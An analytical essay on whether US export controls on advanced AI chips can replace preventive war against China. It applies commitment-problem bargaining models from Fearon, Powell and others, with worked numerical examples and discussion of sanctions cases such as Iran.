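# Chip export controls as a substitute for preventive war: power shifts and the commitment problem

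## Preventive war and economic denial

A state starts a preventive war because its leaders expect it to be weaker relative to the target later. Historians have traced this motive through nearly three thousand years of decisions to go to war. In October 2022 the United States, worried about the growth of its rival China, imposed broad export controls to keep China from buying the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Like a preventive war, a chip embargo can be used to stop another state from growing stronger. Whether the embargo can substitute for the war depends on why states fight over shifting power.

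### Prevention and pre-emption

Public debate often confuses preventive war with pre-emptive war. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. A government pre-empts when it believes an attack is imminent and would rather strike first than second, while it fights a preventive war because it would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and arguably the only clear one in a century. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive, although Washington called the invasion pre-emptive, which confused the meaning of the term for years afterwards.

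Barnes and Stoll (2007), in *Preemptive and Preventive War*, illustrate the distinction with two hypothetical Cold War decisions. If Washington had intercepted a Soviet order for a nuclear first strike and fired before the Soviet missiles launched, that would have been pre-emption. If American leaders had instead concluded only that the Soviet Union would attack some day, and that in a few years it could do far more damage, an American attack on those grounds would have been preventive.

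International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one. A government considering pre-emption has to assess existing forces and, harder, guess whether the enemy has decided to use them, while one considering preventive war has to forecast forces that nobody has built yet. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. German leaders in 1914 believed that industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to defeat. They overestimated Russia's growth, as RAND notes, but their belief still helped push Europe into the First World War.

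In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy sums up the logic of preventive war as "better now than later" and reserves the term for military force. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, which can be one cause among several, because he can think of no war for which this motive was sufficient on its own. The same caution applies to export controls, whose designers had more than one reason for them.

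### Which side starts the war

Theorists agree that shifts in power are dangerous but disagree about which state is likely to start a war. In A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, from the 1950s, it is the rising state. The dominant state has arranged the international order to suit itself, and a large, fast-growing challenger that dislikes the arrangement fights for a better place when the two are roughly equal in power. A challenger that is content with the order can overtake the dominant state peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

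Robert Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, drew from Thucydides a distinction between stable systems, where changes do not threaten the dominant states' vital interests, and unstable ones, where economic and technological change erodes the hierarchy and the leading state's position. Gilpin thought no state could stay dominant permanently. As the gap closes, the rising state has more to gain by challenging the order and the leader has more to gain by striking while it can, so in his theory either side could start a war. In an earlier book, Gilpin had called preventive war the most attractive first response to decline.

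Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) focuses on the declining state. Organski had allowed that a rapid rise might increase the challenger's incentive to fight, but Levy judged this less important than the effect of a narrowing gap on the stronger state. In his account, the preventive motive is stronger when a state expects to lose ground faster, to end up further behind, to be more likely to face a later war, and to be more likely to win now with bearable losses. The decline is relative, so a state whose own forces grow every year can still have the motive if its rival's forces grow faster.

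Knowing who fired first also does not establish who wanted the war. In 1914 German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly because the chancellor believed that the Social Democrats would vote to fund only a defensive war. A declining state can provoke the war it wants, in which case only its leaders' private reasoning will show the motive.

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), doubt that parity has special significance. If both sides can foresee a shift in power, the declining state should make concessions as the other rises, and grievances should not build up until they cause a great war. A predictable shift should affect the rising state's demands in the same way whether that state ends up with 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the other's strength. In their model, a rising state is readier to fight when it dislikes the status quo, tolerates risk and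 expects war to do it little harm. They argue that great wars begin as small ones that other powers then join. All of this depends on concessions holding. A declining state may refuse to make them because its rival can demand more after growing stronger, which theorists call the commitment problem.

This disagreement bears directly on chip policy. If Organski is right, keeping China well short of parity keeps the peace. If Kim and Morrow are right, it has no such effect, and a government that spends heavily to hold a rival below parity gains little safety. In Levy's account, denial has the narrower purpose of changing what the declining state's leaders expect.

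### Denial as an alternative to attack

According to an article on Bismarck in Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have usually bought weapons and conscripted soldiers rather than attacked, despite a strong incentive to act while a window of opportunity is open. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Levy lists other options for a declining state: covert action, an arms build-up, alliances, economic revitalisation and "other forms of containment". He writes that these have the same aim as preventive war.

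Economic denial belongs on that list, under containment. Levy remarked in the 1987 article that alliances deal with the symptoms of a future threat, whereas an attack sometimes offers the hope of reaching its true source, which he said is often economic. Denying a rival a vital input targets an economic source directly, without force. That makes it a more plausible substitute for war than a new ally, at least where such an input exists.

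Some governments now think that compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, is a strategic resource. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes it as the main unit for measuring competition between the United States and China. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and by 2030 a single leading model may need millions. According to Harithas, strategic planners think that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Such a lead, which theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, could let a country impose its will on other states and keep that position. The planners may be wrong, but as in 1914, a mistaken forecast can frighten a government as much as a correct one. China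 has also treated compute as a national resource, and in 2022 it launched a network to pool processing capacity across the country.

Today's weapons need far less advanced chips than those at the leading edge. Bradford, Li and Waxman point out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025) that the latest American stealth fighter still relies on a type of chip that dates from twenty years ago, while a new iPhone may contain chips many generations ahead. So the military argument for denying China leading-edge chips rests largely on what AI might do for its armed forces later.

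Chip denial means using export controls to keep a rival from obtaining advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote use of them through a data centre elsewhere. American rules restrict what firms may supply, and they also apply to chip factories abroad that use American equipment. Bottlenecks in the supply chain make this feasible. One Dutch company, ASML, produces the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. A denied state can still smuggle chips, push older machines harder or write software that needs less compute, so CSIS describes the goal as raising the price of entry rather than achieving a perfect embargo.

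### What American officials said they wanted

In July 2021 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned that long-term American leadership in technology "is not assured" (White House 2021). On 16 September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan 2022), a speech at a technology summit, he changed the target of export controls. The older policy had been a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The broad controls on China followed three weeks later. CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a trade-policy commentary, judged some of the speech familiar and some of it new.

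A goal of staying two generations ahead lets the rival advance as long as the leader advances too. When the goal changes to the largest possible lead, any gain by the rival is a loss for the leader, and slowing the rival is as good as speeding up at home.

Much of this matches Levy's description of a preventive motive. Sullivan spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and ready to spend almost without limit, and he said the strategic environment had changed. He also tied the aim to relative position rather than to any particular dispute. Levy holds that power is the primary issue on the preventive path to war and that specific disputes are secondary. China could make concessions on trade, or even on Taiwan, without giving the United States what its policy seeks, which is the widest technological lead available.

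Sullivan said in the speech that the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown export controls to be "more than just a preventative tool". By "preventative" he meant keeping technology out of the wrong hands, not preventive war. He argued that controls could also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, degrade its forces on the battlefield. Against Russia, which was already at war in Ukraine, that is attrition, but against a rising state in peacetime it would come close to the purpose Levy ascribes to preventive war, which is to degrade the adversary's capabilities while the opportunity lasts.

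Other parts of the speech fit the preventive reading poorly. Sullivan did not call war with China inevitable or compare a war now with a war later, so the speech does not meet two of Levy's four expectations. Controls and other protective measures were only the third of four pillars, after investment at home (including $52 billion for semiconductors) and the recruitment of scientific talent. The fourth was work with allies. Sullivan also wanted to stop competitors from stealing intellectual property and from using American technology against their own people.

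A rough way to sort these reasons is to ask which would still apply if China stopped growing. The human-rights reason would, since a government can refuse to equip the police of a stagnant dictatorship. The commercial reason would too, because theft is objectionable whoever commits it. Military end use is harder to classify. States have long refused to arm possible enemies, and they can do so without expecting to decline. But refusing to sell chips for civilian data centres because of what armies may one day do with them involves a judgement about future power. The demand for the largest possible lead makes little sense without a rival that is catching up.

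### Containment and the word "war"

According to Bradford and colleagues, China views the American measures as an attempt to contain its economic and military growth, and it has responded by trying to become self-sufficient in technology. In a harsher opinion piece on Sullivan's remarks for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Keith Lamb (2022) attributed a "Cold War mentality" to that autumn's American national security strategy; CGTN noted that the views were his own. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, describes containment as the earlier, more defensive policy and argues that the United States has since gone on the offensive by imposing steep costs. A planner in Beijing could conclude from Sullivan's own words, without a hostile reading of them, that the United States is pursuing containment.

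Some writers go further and call the controls war. A 2023 *New York Times* article on America's "silicon blockade" was headlined "An Act of War", and Bradford and colleagues call the October 2022 rules an "economic bomb". But they treat "war" as rhetoric that reflects the perceived stakes, and they show that the rivals fight largely through law, using export licences, subsidies and limits on foreign investment. The objection to the word is that states enforce export controls with legal penalties rather than force, whereas a navy may sink ships that defy a blockade. RAND accordingly classes non-military measures in peacetime as alternatives to anticipatory attack, even when they rest on the same forecast about an adversary.

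In this report, it is more useful to reserve the word "war" for armed force. If economic denial already counts as war, it cannot be a substitute for war, and the risk that it leads to armed conflict is easily overlooked. Those who call denial a form of war can reply that effects matter more than instruments. They can argue that thorough denial might reduce a country's future power as much as a lost military campaign would, and leaders in Beijing may well see it that way.

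Economic denial might remove the leading state's reason to attack, if that state's leaders stop expecting a serious decline, or it might only postpone it. Levy observes that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Denial would face the same problem if the denied state built its own chip industry.

The remaining possibility is that denial gives the target a reason for preventive war. Levy writes that two states can have preventive motives at once, for instance when one measures its position globally and the other regionally. He suggests 1941 as an example. The United States may have put pressure on Japan partly to stop an expansionist power from eroding its global position, and Japan may have attacked Pearl Harbor partly to consolidate its regional superiority while it still could. Dale Copeland gives a similar account but stresses Japan's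 fear of losing access to resources. RAND does not count the attack as anticipatory, because Japan struck to clear the way for its conquest of Southeast Asia. But RAND also says Japan pursued that conquest because it needed oil before an American embargo could cripple its war in China.

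## Why a promise of future restraint is not believed

An expected decline does not by itself explain a war. A rising state has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it could make concessions now and promise more for later. The declining state could accept them and avoid the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) complained that writers on preventive war seldom asked what prevents such a bargain. He argued that it fails because nobody can hold the rising state to its promise. If that is right, a government in Washington could believe everything Beijing says about its present intentions and still want to limit China's future power.

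### The bargain that should exist

War destroys things that the two sides could otherwise have divided. Whatever terms a war produces, both states would have been better off agreeing to them without fighting. Even a winner that thinks its gains justified the losses would have preferred to get the same gains without a war.

Fearon illustrates this with two people bargaining over $100. If they cannot agree they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Together they save $40 by not fighting, which is the bargaining surplus. The argument requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling and can divide what is in dispute. Fearon thought states could nearly always divide it, with one paying the other if necessary. The United States bought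 Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, this view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced the older view in widely used textbooks that states fight because they want something. Wanting something is still necessary for a war, but it is no longer considered a full explanation.

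Fearon gives two main reasons why bargaining fails. One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia did how good its own army was, but could not have proved this without giving away its plans.

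The other reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when both sides have all the relevant information and agree on who would win.

Better intelligence can help with private information but not with a commitment problem. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became surer of his aims and less willing to satisfy them. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that purely informational accounts give an odd reading of that year, because they imply that Britain would have met Hitler's demands if it had known what they were. Similarly, American analysts could count every AI chip in China without learning how to hold a stronger China to its promises ten years from now.

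### What a declining state fears

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. War will still be destructive then, and the stronger rival will probably be able to get what it wants without fighting. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over it because the United States relied on oil.

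Germany and Austria-Hungary had a similar fear in 1914. Without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might have broken up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to adopt a somewhat bolder policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon does not claim that this logic alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the preventive motive probably made them more willing to risk war.

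A rising state need not be greedy or dishonest for its promise to be doubted. It may sincerely intend to keep its word and still have a strong incentive to demand more once it can. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than conceding to larger demands, the rising state would gain no leverage from its growth, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. But when the time comes, the declining state will prefer conceding to fighting.

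### How much the rising state can promise

In Powell's version of the argument, a rising state can credibly offer only a limited amount. Two states divide a prize worth 1, such as territory or influence, in each of an endless series of rounds. The rising state has probability p of winning a war fought now and p + D of winning one fought in any later round, so D is the size of the power shift. War destroys a fraction d of the prize in every round, and the winner eliminates the loser and keeps what is left. Both states value a prize in the next round at δ times the same prize today, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. The whole stream of prizes is then worth 1/(1 − δ).

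If the declining state fights at once, it wins with probability 1 − p. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, the rising state can hand over at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. From the next round on, the rising state could fight and expect (p + D)(1 − d) of every prize, so nobody will believe a promise to live on less than that. The declining state can count on the remainder at best. Waiting is therefore worth no more than

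1 + δ[1 − (p + D)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

The declining state attacks when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ(p + D)(1 − d) > 1.

For very patient states δ is almost 1, so p cancels out and the left side becomes (1 + D)(1 − d). War then follows when

D(1 − d) > d.

The left side of the inequality is what the declining state gains by fighting now rather than later, and the right side is what the war destroys. The starting odds drop out, so for patient states it matters how far the odds are about to move, not who is ahead today. This fits Kim and Morrow's doubts that parity is especially dangerous. If fighting would destroy half the prize or more, no shift can satisfy the inequality, which is one reason to consider states with nuclear weapons separately.

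### A worked example

Suppose that the rising state would win a war today with probability 0.4, that war destroys a fifth of the prize, and that the discount factor is 0.95. If the prize is worth 1 each round, the whole stream is worth 20. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of that, or 9.6. Its expected payoff from waiting depends on how strong its rival will be in the next round.

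| | Rival's odds rise to 0.6 | Rival's odds rise to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Most the rival can give today | 1 | 1 |
| Most it can credibly promise for later | 9.88 | 8.36 |
| Most that waiting can bring | 10.88 | 9.36 |
| Result | A deal is possible | War |

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) offers a shorter test, which adds up what each side can secure by force. As shares of the whole, the declining state can secure 0.48 now, and after a jump to 0.7 the rising state can secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in the next round. With the second figure discounted, the total is 0.48 + 0.95 × 0.56 = 1.012. This is more than the whole, so no division can satisfy both states. After a jump to 0.6, the total is 0.48 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.936, which leaves something to bargain over. The total reaches 1 when the jump is to about 0.68.

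In the case that leads to war, both states would be better off splitting every prize evenly forever. That split would be worth 10 to each, whereas war is worth 9.6 to the declining state and only 6.4 to the rising state. But in the second round the rising state could expect 0.56 of each prize by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.5. The deal fails because the rising state will grow stronger, even though that state loses more from the war than its rival does.

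The shortfall in this case is only 0.24 of a single prize. A rising state that could borrow that much and hand it over today would prevent the war. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell makes the general point that capital markets and foreign aid could ease the problem. But it is hard to see who would lend a great power enough to buy off another.

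A jump to 0.6 is safe only on the generous assumption that the declining state keeps the surplus in later rounds. It does so in the 2006 model because it makes the offers. In the handbook chapter, the rising state makes the offers and leaves its rival no more than the rival could get by fighting, which would be 0.32 of each later prize with the numbers above. Waiting would then be worth about 7.1 to the declining state, less than the 9.6 from fighting, so it would attack. In the model, then, a jump past the threshold makes war certain, while a smaller jump leaves room for a deal without guaranteeing one.

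### The general condition

Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one round exceeds the bargaining surplus. He measures the shift by how much more the rising state could secure by force in the next round than it can now. In the example, it can secure 6.4 now. After a jump to 0.7, it could secure the equivalent of 10.64 a round later. This gain of 4.24 exceeds the surplus of 4, the amount war would destroy. After a jump to 0.6, the gain is only 2.72, which the surplus can cover.

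In the 2004 article, Powell finds the same structure outside wars between states, in models of coups, long civil wars and political parties that lock in rigid policies because they expect to lose office. In each, a temporarily strong actor uses its strength before losing it.

The same argument covers pre-emption. Suppose a state wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if its enemy does. A state that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first, and so accepts a fall of 2f in its probability of winning. For patient states, war follows when 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the earlier inequality with 2f in place of D.

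Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon showed that this kind of problem leads to war only when a concession abruptly changes the odds of winning a war; if the parties can trade in small enough steps, they never fight. Selling advanced chips to a rival may be a concession of this kind, because the chips could strengthen the rival's position in the next negotiation.

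Powell describes how war can happen without a shift in power. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying for deterrence forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". In the running example, at least one side would prefer war if the two together spent more than a fifth of their resources on arms in every round. Slowing a rival's growth does not remove this motive if the rival is already strong enough to need deterring.

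### Does fighting solve the problem?

The main theoretical objection comes from *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007), which argues that an explanation of war must show how fighting removes whatever caused it. In Powell's model, fighting removes the commitment problem by eliminating one of the states. But 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. If two states can make peace while the commitment problem persists, it is hard to argue that the problem caused their war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) had already argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

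Leventoğlu and Slantchev instead model war as a series of battles. In each round, the two sides bargain and then decide whether to attack. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse, but a side that attacks by surprise runs no risk of collapse in that battle. A peace agreement lasts only if the war that would follow a surprise attack is destructive enough to deter it. However, both sides know they would stop such a war at the first good opportunity, so neither can credibly threaten a long one. Leventoğlu and Slantchev therefore say that large, rapid shifts in power are not sufficient for war. A state facing a large shift might remain at peace if it could credibly threaten long and destructive retaliation.

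Fighting then solves the problem by destroying some of what there is to win. In the main example, each side starts with 30 units and they dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's holdings and carries an 18 per cent chance that one of them collapses. If neither collapses, they fight twelve battles and make peace in the thirteenth round, when the total has fallen from 72 to 48 and a surprise attack is no longer tempting enough to prevent a settlement. An equal division leaves each with 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by conceding the prize at the start.

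The example shows that a limited war can be rational even when both sides foresee how it will go. It is weaker evidence of how often such wars end in a settlement. Each battle carries an 18 per cent risk that one side is defeated, so the chance that both sides survive all twelve is only about 9 per cent, and most wars in the example end in one side's defeat.

In the handbook chapter, Powell replies that Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model is another case of his own mechanism. They give this some support by describing one of their central conditions for war as analogous to his. Powell also does not claim that a shift in the chance of winning is enough to cause war regardless of how destructive the fighting would be. For patient states, a rise of 0.3 in that chance leads to war if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, but not if it destroys three tenths. Lake and Wan likewise treat the work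 on how wars end as an extension of bargaining theory, and think that doubts about whether leaders are rational pose the greater challenge.

This seems a fair defence of the mechanism, but the objection still counts against the simplest version of the model, in which the declining state compares waiting with a war that settles the matter for good. A rival whose data centres or chip factories were attacked would survive and, as Levy warned, could rebuild. A limited strike is therefore worth less than the 9.6 in the example, unless it destroys so much that the later shift becomes small.

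Powell concedes that a shift larger than the bargaining surplus may seem implausible. States can partly offset a setback by moving money from consumption to arms. In the 2004 article he recalls his earlier judgement that differences in economic growth probably change military power too slowly to cause war in this way. In the running example, the shift causes war only if the rival's chance of winning rises by more than 28 percentage points before the two sides can adjust their bargain, and the same rise spread over many rounds is far less dangerous. An argument for preventive war over AI therefore depends on AI doing something that ordinary growth does not, such as giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage within a few years, and on leaders expecting this strongly enough to act on it.

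## What denial does to a shift in power

In the running example, a rival whose chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in one round cannot offer the declining state enough to prevent an attack, but it can if its chance rises only to 0.68. Export controls could therefore prevent a war without stopping the rival's rise, as long as they limited it to 0.68 or spread it over enough time. They could also be too weak to prevent the war, or so strict that the denied state had a reason to attack instead.

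### Cap, slow, postpone, reverse

Denial can cap a power shift, leaving the rival weaker than it would otherwise have been. It can slow the shift by spreading it over several rounds, or postpone it so that the same jump comes later. It can also reverse the shift, so that the rival loses power it already has.

The table applies Powell's shorter test to each case. Two states cannot strike a deal if the shares they could each secure by force add up to more than 1. War still destroys a fifth of the prize, and the discount factor is 0.95 in all but one row. The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the United States and China.

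| Effect of denial | Denied state's chance of winning | Total | Who has a motive to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, then 0.7 | 0.48 + 0.95 × 0.56 = 1.012 | The denier |
| Cap | 0.4, then 0.6 | 0.48 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.936 | Neither |
| Slow | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, then 0.7 | 0.48 + 0.857 × 0.56 = 0.960 | Neither |
| Slow, with a discount factor of 0.99 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, then 0.7 | 0.48 + 0.970 × 0.56 = 1.023 | The denier |
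| Postpone | 0.4 for three more rounds, then 0.7 | 1.012 on the eve of the jump | The denier, three rounds later |
| Reverse | 0.4, then 0.1 | 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.72 = 1.004 | The denied state |

A cap at 0.6 removes the denier's motive for preventive war, even though the rival gains 20 points and becomes the likelier winner of a war. Relying on such a cap means accepting a rival stronger than oneself, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the largest possible lead. How much the controls have to reduce the rival's rise depends on how far it would have risen without them. Taking off two points is enough if AI would have carried the rival to 0.7, which is just over the threshold, but the controls would have to take off about 27 points if it would have reached 0.95.

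Slowing the rival's rise gives it more rounds in which it can concede the whole prize to the denier before reaching full strength. With three such rounds instead of one, waiting is worth up to 10.4 to the denier, more than the 9.6 it could expect from fighting.

Postponing the jump delays the war but does not prevent it. If the jump comes three rounds later, the total at the start is 0.936, as low as under the cap, so an official who checked in the first round would conclude that the controls had worked. The total then climbs to 0.960 and 0.985, and reaches 1.012 just before the jump. The delay has some value because the two sides go on dividing an undamaged prize until the war. Fighting at once leaves them 16 of a possible 20 between them, and fighting three rounds later leaves about 16.6, so the delay saves roughly a seventh of what war would destroy. It also allows time for events the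 model omits, such as a treaty or a change of government. Theory cannot settle whether real controls cap a rise or only postpone it, because that depends on factories and smugglers.

If denial reverses the shift in power, the two states change places. The denied state could secure 0.32 by fighting today. Once it had fallen to 0.1, the denier could secure 0.72. These add up to just above 1, so the denied state would rather fight now, whatever the denier promises to do later. Japan's fear of losing its oil in 1941 resembles this case. If the denied state fell only to 0.2, the total would be 0.928, which leaves room for a deal.

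In this example, neither side has a motive for preventive war if denial leaves the rival's chance of winning between about 0.11 and 0.68. For very patient states, the range narrows to between 0.15 and 0.65. Such states can avoid war by bargaining if the shift in either direction is no larger than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. That limit is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize but only 11 when it destroys a tenth, so the denier has to control the shift more precisely when war is less destructive.

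### When a gradual rise still leads to war

Powell's general condition compares the bargaining surplus with the shift in power in a single round, so it draws attention to sudden shifts. Krainin (2015) showed that a long, gradual shift can also cause a preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay.

In the table's row with a discount factor of 0.99, the rival gains 10 points a round, and the declining state attacks in the first round even though no single step would justify a war. The total for each step is about 0.88, well below 1, but the declining state also considers later rounds. At this discount factor the whole stream of prizes is worth 100, and fighting now would bring the declining state 48. If it waits, it can collect at most three full prizes, worth just under 3, and then 0.44 of every later prize, worth about 42.7, which adds up to less than 46.

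With a discount factor of 0.95, the same three payments count for much more relative to the long future in which the rival is strong, so peace is possible. The discount factor has to be below about 0.976 for this to hold. To make the rise to 0.7 safe, the controls would have to spread it over two rounds at 0.95 and over eight at 0.99.

Speed still matters, as Powell emphasises, but it should be judged against how far ahead leaders look, because the length of a single bargaining round is arbitrary. Suppose leaders discount the future by 1 per cent a year and a rival needs three years to climb from 0.4 to 0.7. If the two states bargain once every three years, the climb is one large jump and fails Powell's test, but if they bargain every month, it is 36 small steps, each of which passes. Comparing the beginning of the rise with its end, as Krainin's result suggests, gives the same answer in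 both cases.

Krainin presents the result as a link between the bargaining models and power transition theory, which attributes dangerous shifts to decades of industrial growth. The result also makes Powell's earlier judgement that economic growth usually changes military power too slowly to cause war less reassuring. Slow growth is reassuring only if the declining state's leaders discount the future enough, or if the total shift stays small.

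The result means that chip denial is a less reliable remedy when it slows the shift in power than when it caps it. A cap at 0.6 passes the test however patient the leaders are, because the total is 0.96 even with no discounting. Slowing works only if leaders care much more about the next few years than about the decades after them. That may be true of a president thinking about the next election, but it isn't true of planners who expect the winner of the AI race to found a hundred-year dynasty, and those planners are the most likely to recommend a preventive attack.

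### Freezing a rival's compute

If China's compute stands still while the denier's compute keeps growing, China will lose ground, even though advocates of export controls sometimes speak of holding it where it is. Levy's point that decline is relative applies to the denied state as much as to the state that fears being overtaken.

A formula that economists use for contests shows how quickly this can happen. A country's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined effort, with each side's effort weighted by how effectively it is used. *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to disputes over sanctions, and others have applied it to war. Suppose that only compute counted, that both sides used it equally well, and that the denier had 60 units and the rival 40. The rival's chance of winning would be 0.4,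 as in the running example. If controls then froze the rival at 40 while the denier doubled its own stock every round, the rival's chance would fall to 0.25, then to 0.14, then to 0.08, even though the rival had lost no chips.

This gives the rival a motive to attack only if it is patient enough. For the decline over three rounds, the total is 0.95 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 1.04 at a discount factor of 0.99, so a patient government in the rival's position would want to fight at the outset, while its chance of winning was still 0.4.

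Real wars also depend on ships, missiles, geography and allies, so a frozen stock of chips would move the odds much less than this. The denied state can also get more out of each chip, and doubling that efficiency would cancel one doubling of the denier's compute. Still, denial clearly shifts the balance toward the denier. To hold it at 0.4, the denier would have to let the rival's compute grow as fast as its own.

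The older American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead was close to what this report calls a cap. If each generation of chips doubles performance, a rival two generations behind always has chips a quarter as good. The aim Sullivan announced in 2022, the largest possible lead, doesn't set a fixed ratio. If the new policy succeeded completely, it would be a reversal.

If a sufficient lead in AI would be decisive, few outcomes may lie between 0.11 and 0.68. The rival might end up at 0.95 without denial, while with it the denier might pull so far ahead that the rival ends up at 0.05. Denial would then shift the motive for war from the denier to the rival. If AI instead brings more modest military gains, many more outcomes lie within that range, but the motive for a preventive attack was also weaker to begin with. Denial reduces the risk of war most between these extremes, where AI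 matters enough to frighten the declining state but not so much that a lead would be decisive.

### Weak, moderate and severe sanctions

*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) is the most direct study of denial as an alternative to preventive war. McCormack and Pascoe argue that states use sanctions as a tool of military containment, to smooth shifts in power that would otherwise lead to war. Most research on sanctions is about whether they changed the target's behaviour, but McCormack and Pascoe consider sanctions meant to stop the target from growing stronger, whether or not it concedes anything.

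In their model, two states bargain while their relative power shifts, and one of them can impose sanctions. According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article, the model assumes that sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them. How severe the sanctions can be depends on how much the two economies rely on each other's trade.

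The outcome then depends on how severe the sanctions are. Weak sanctions leave the shift in power largely intact and so fail to prevent a war. Severe sanctions can drive the target to arm rapidly, or to attack before they take effect. Moderate sanctions reduce the target's military capability and sharply lower the probability of war. The Digest calls the target's attack pre-emptive, but the target's motive would be preventive.

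The range in the running example has the same shape, with a motive for the denier above 0.68 and a motive for the denied state below about 0.11. The example also suggests why "moderate" is hard to define in advance. Severity depends on where the sanctions leave the balance of power, so the same embargo might be too weak against a fast-growing rival and too severe against a stagnant one. An initially moderate control can also become severe later, without any change in the rules, if the denier's own power keeps growing.

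The assumption that sanctions shift power to the sender is plausible for chips but not guaranteed. A chip firm that loses a large foreign market has less money for research, and the denied state has a stronger reason to build up competitors. If those effects were large enough, denial would hasten the sender's decline instead of preventing it.

McCormack and Pascoe discuss two cases of sanctions meant to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the American sanctions on Iran during its 1980s war with Iraq. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown dramatically beforehand, and its equipment depended on Western parts. Once the supply stopped, Iran turned to poor replacements that left many machines unusable. According to the Digest, only 12 of its original 500 helicopters were working by the end of the war. Iran had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war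 and less than a quarter of the aircraft it had planned for. Iran did not attack the United States to escape the sanctions.

The case is good evidence that an embargo can cripple an army that depends on foreign parts, but weaker evidence that the embargo averted a preventive war. Iran spent those years fighting Iraq, so the helicopter figure reflects combat as well as missing parts, and Iran had little capacity left to attack a superpower. To show that sanctions replaced a war, one would also need signs that Washington would otherwise have attacked Iran to stop its growth. Unlike a helicopter, a chip that is already running needs few imported parts, so a chip embargo limits a rival's growth much more than it degrades what the rival already has.

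Later sanctions on Iran, by contrast, may have made war more likely. The preface to *How Sanctions Work* says that the first Trump administration's "maximum pressure" campaign made Iran more aggressive and more willing to take risks. In January 2020 Iran fired nearly two dozen ballistic missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops. The preface concludes that such sanctions could be a cause of war rather than an alternative to it, which fits the prediction about severe sanctions. But Iran fired the missiles in retaliation for the American killing of its general Qassem Soleimani, so the sanctions were at most part of the cause.

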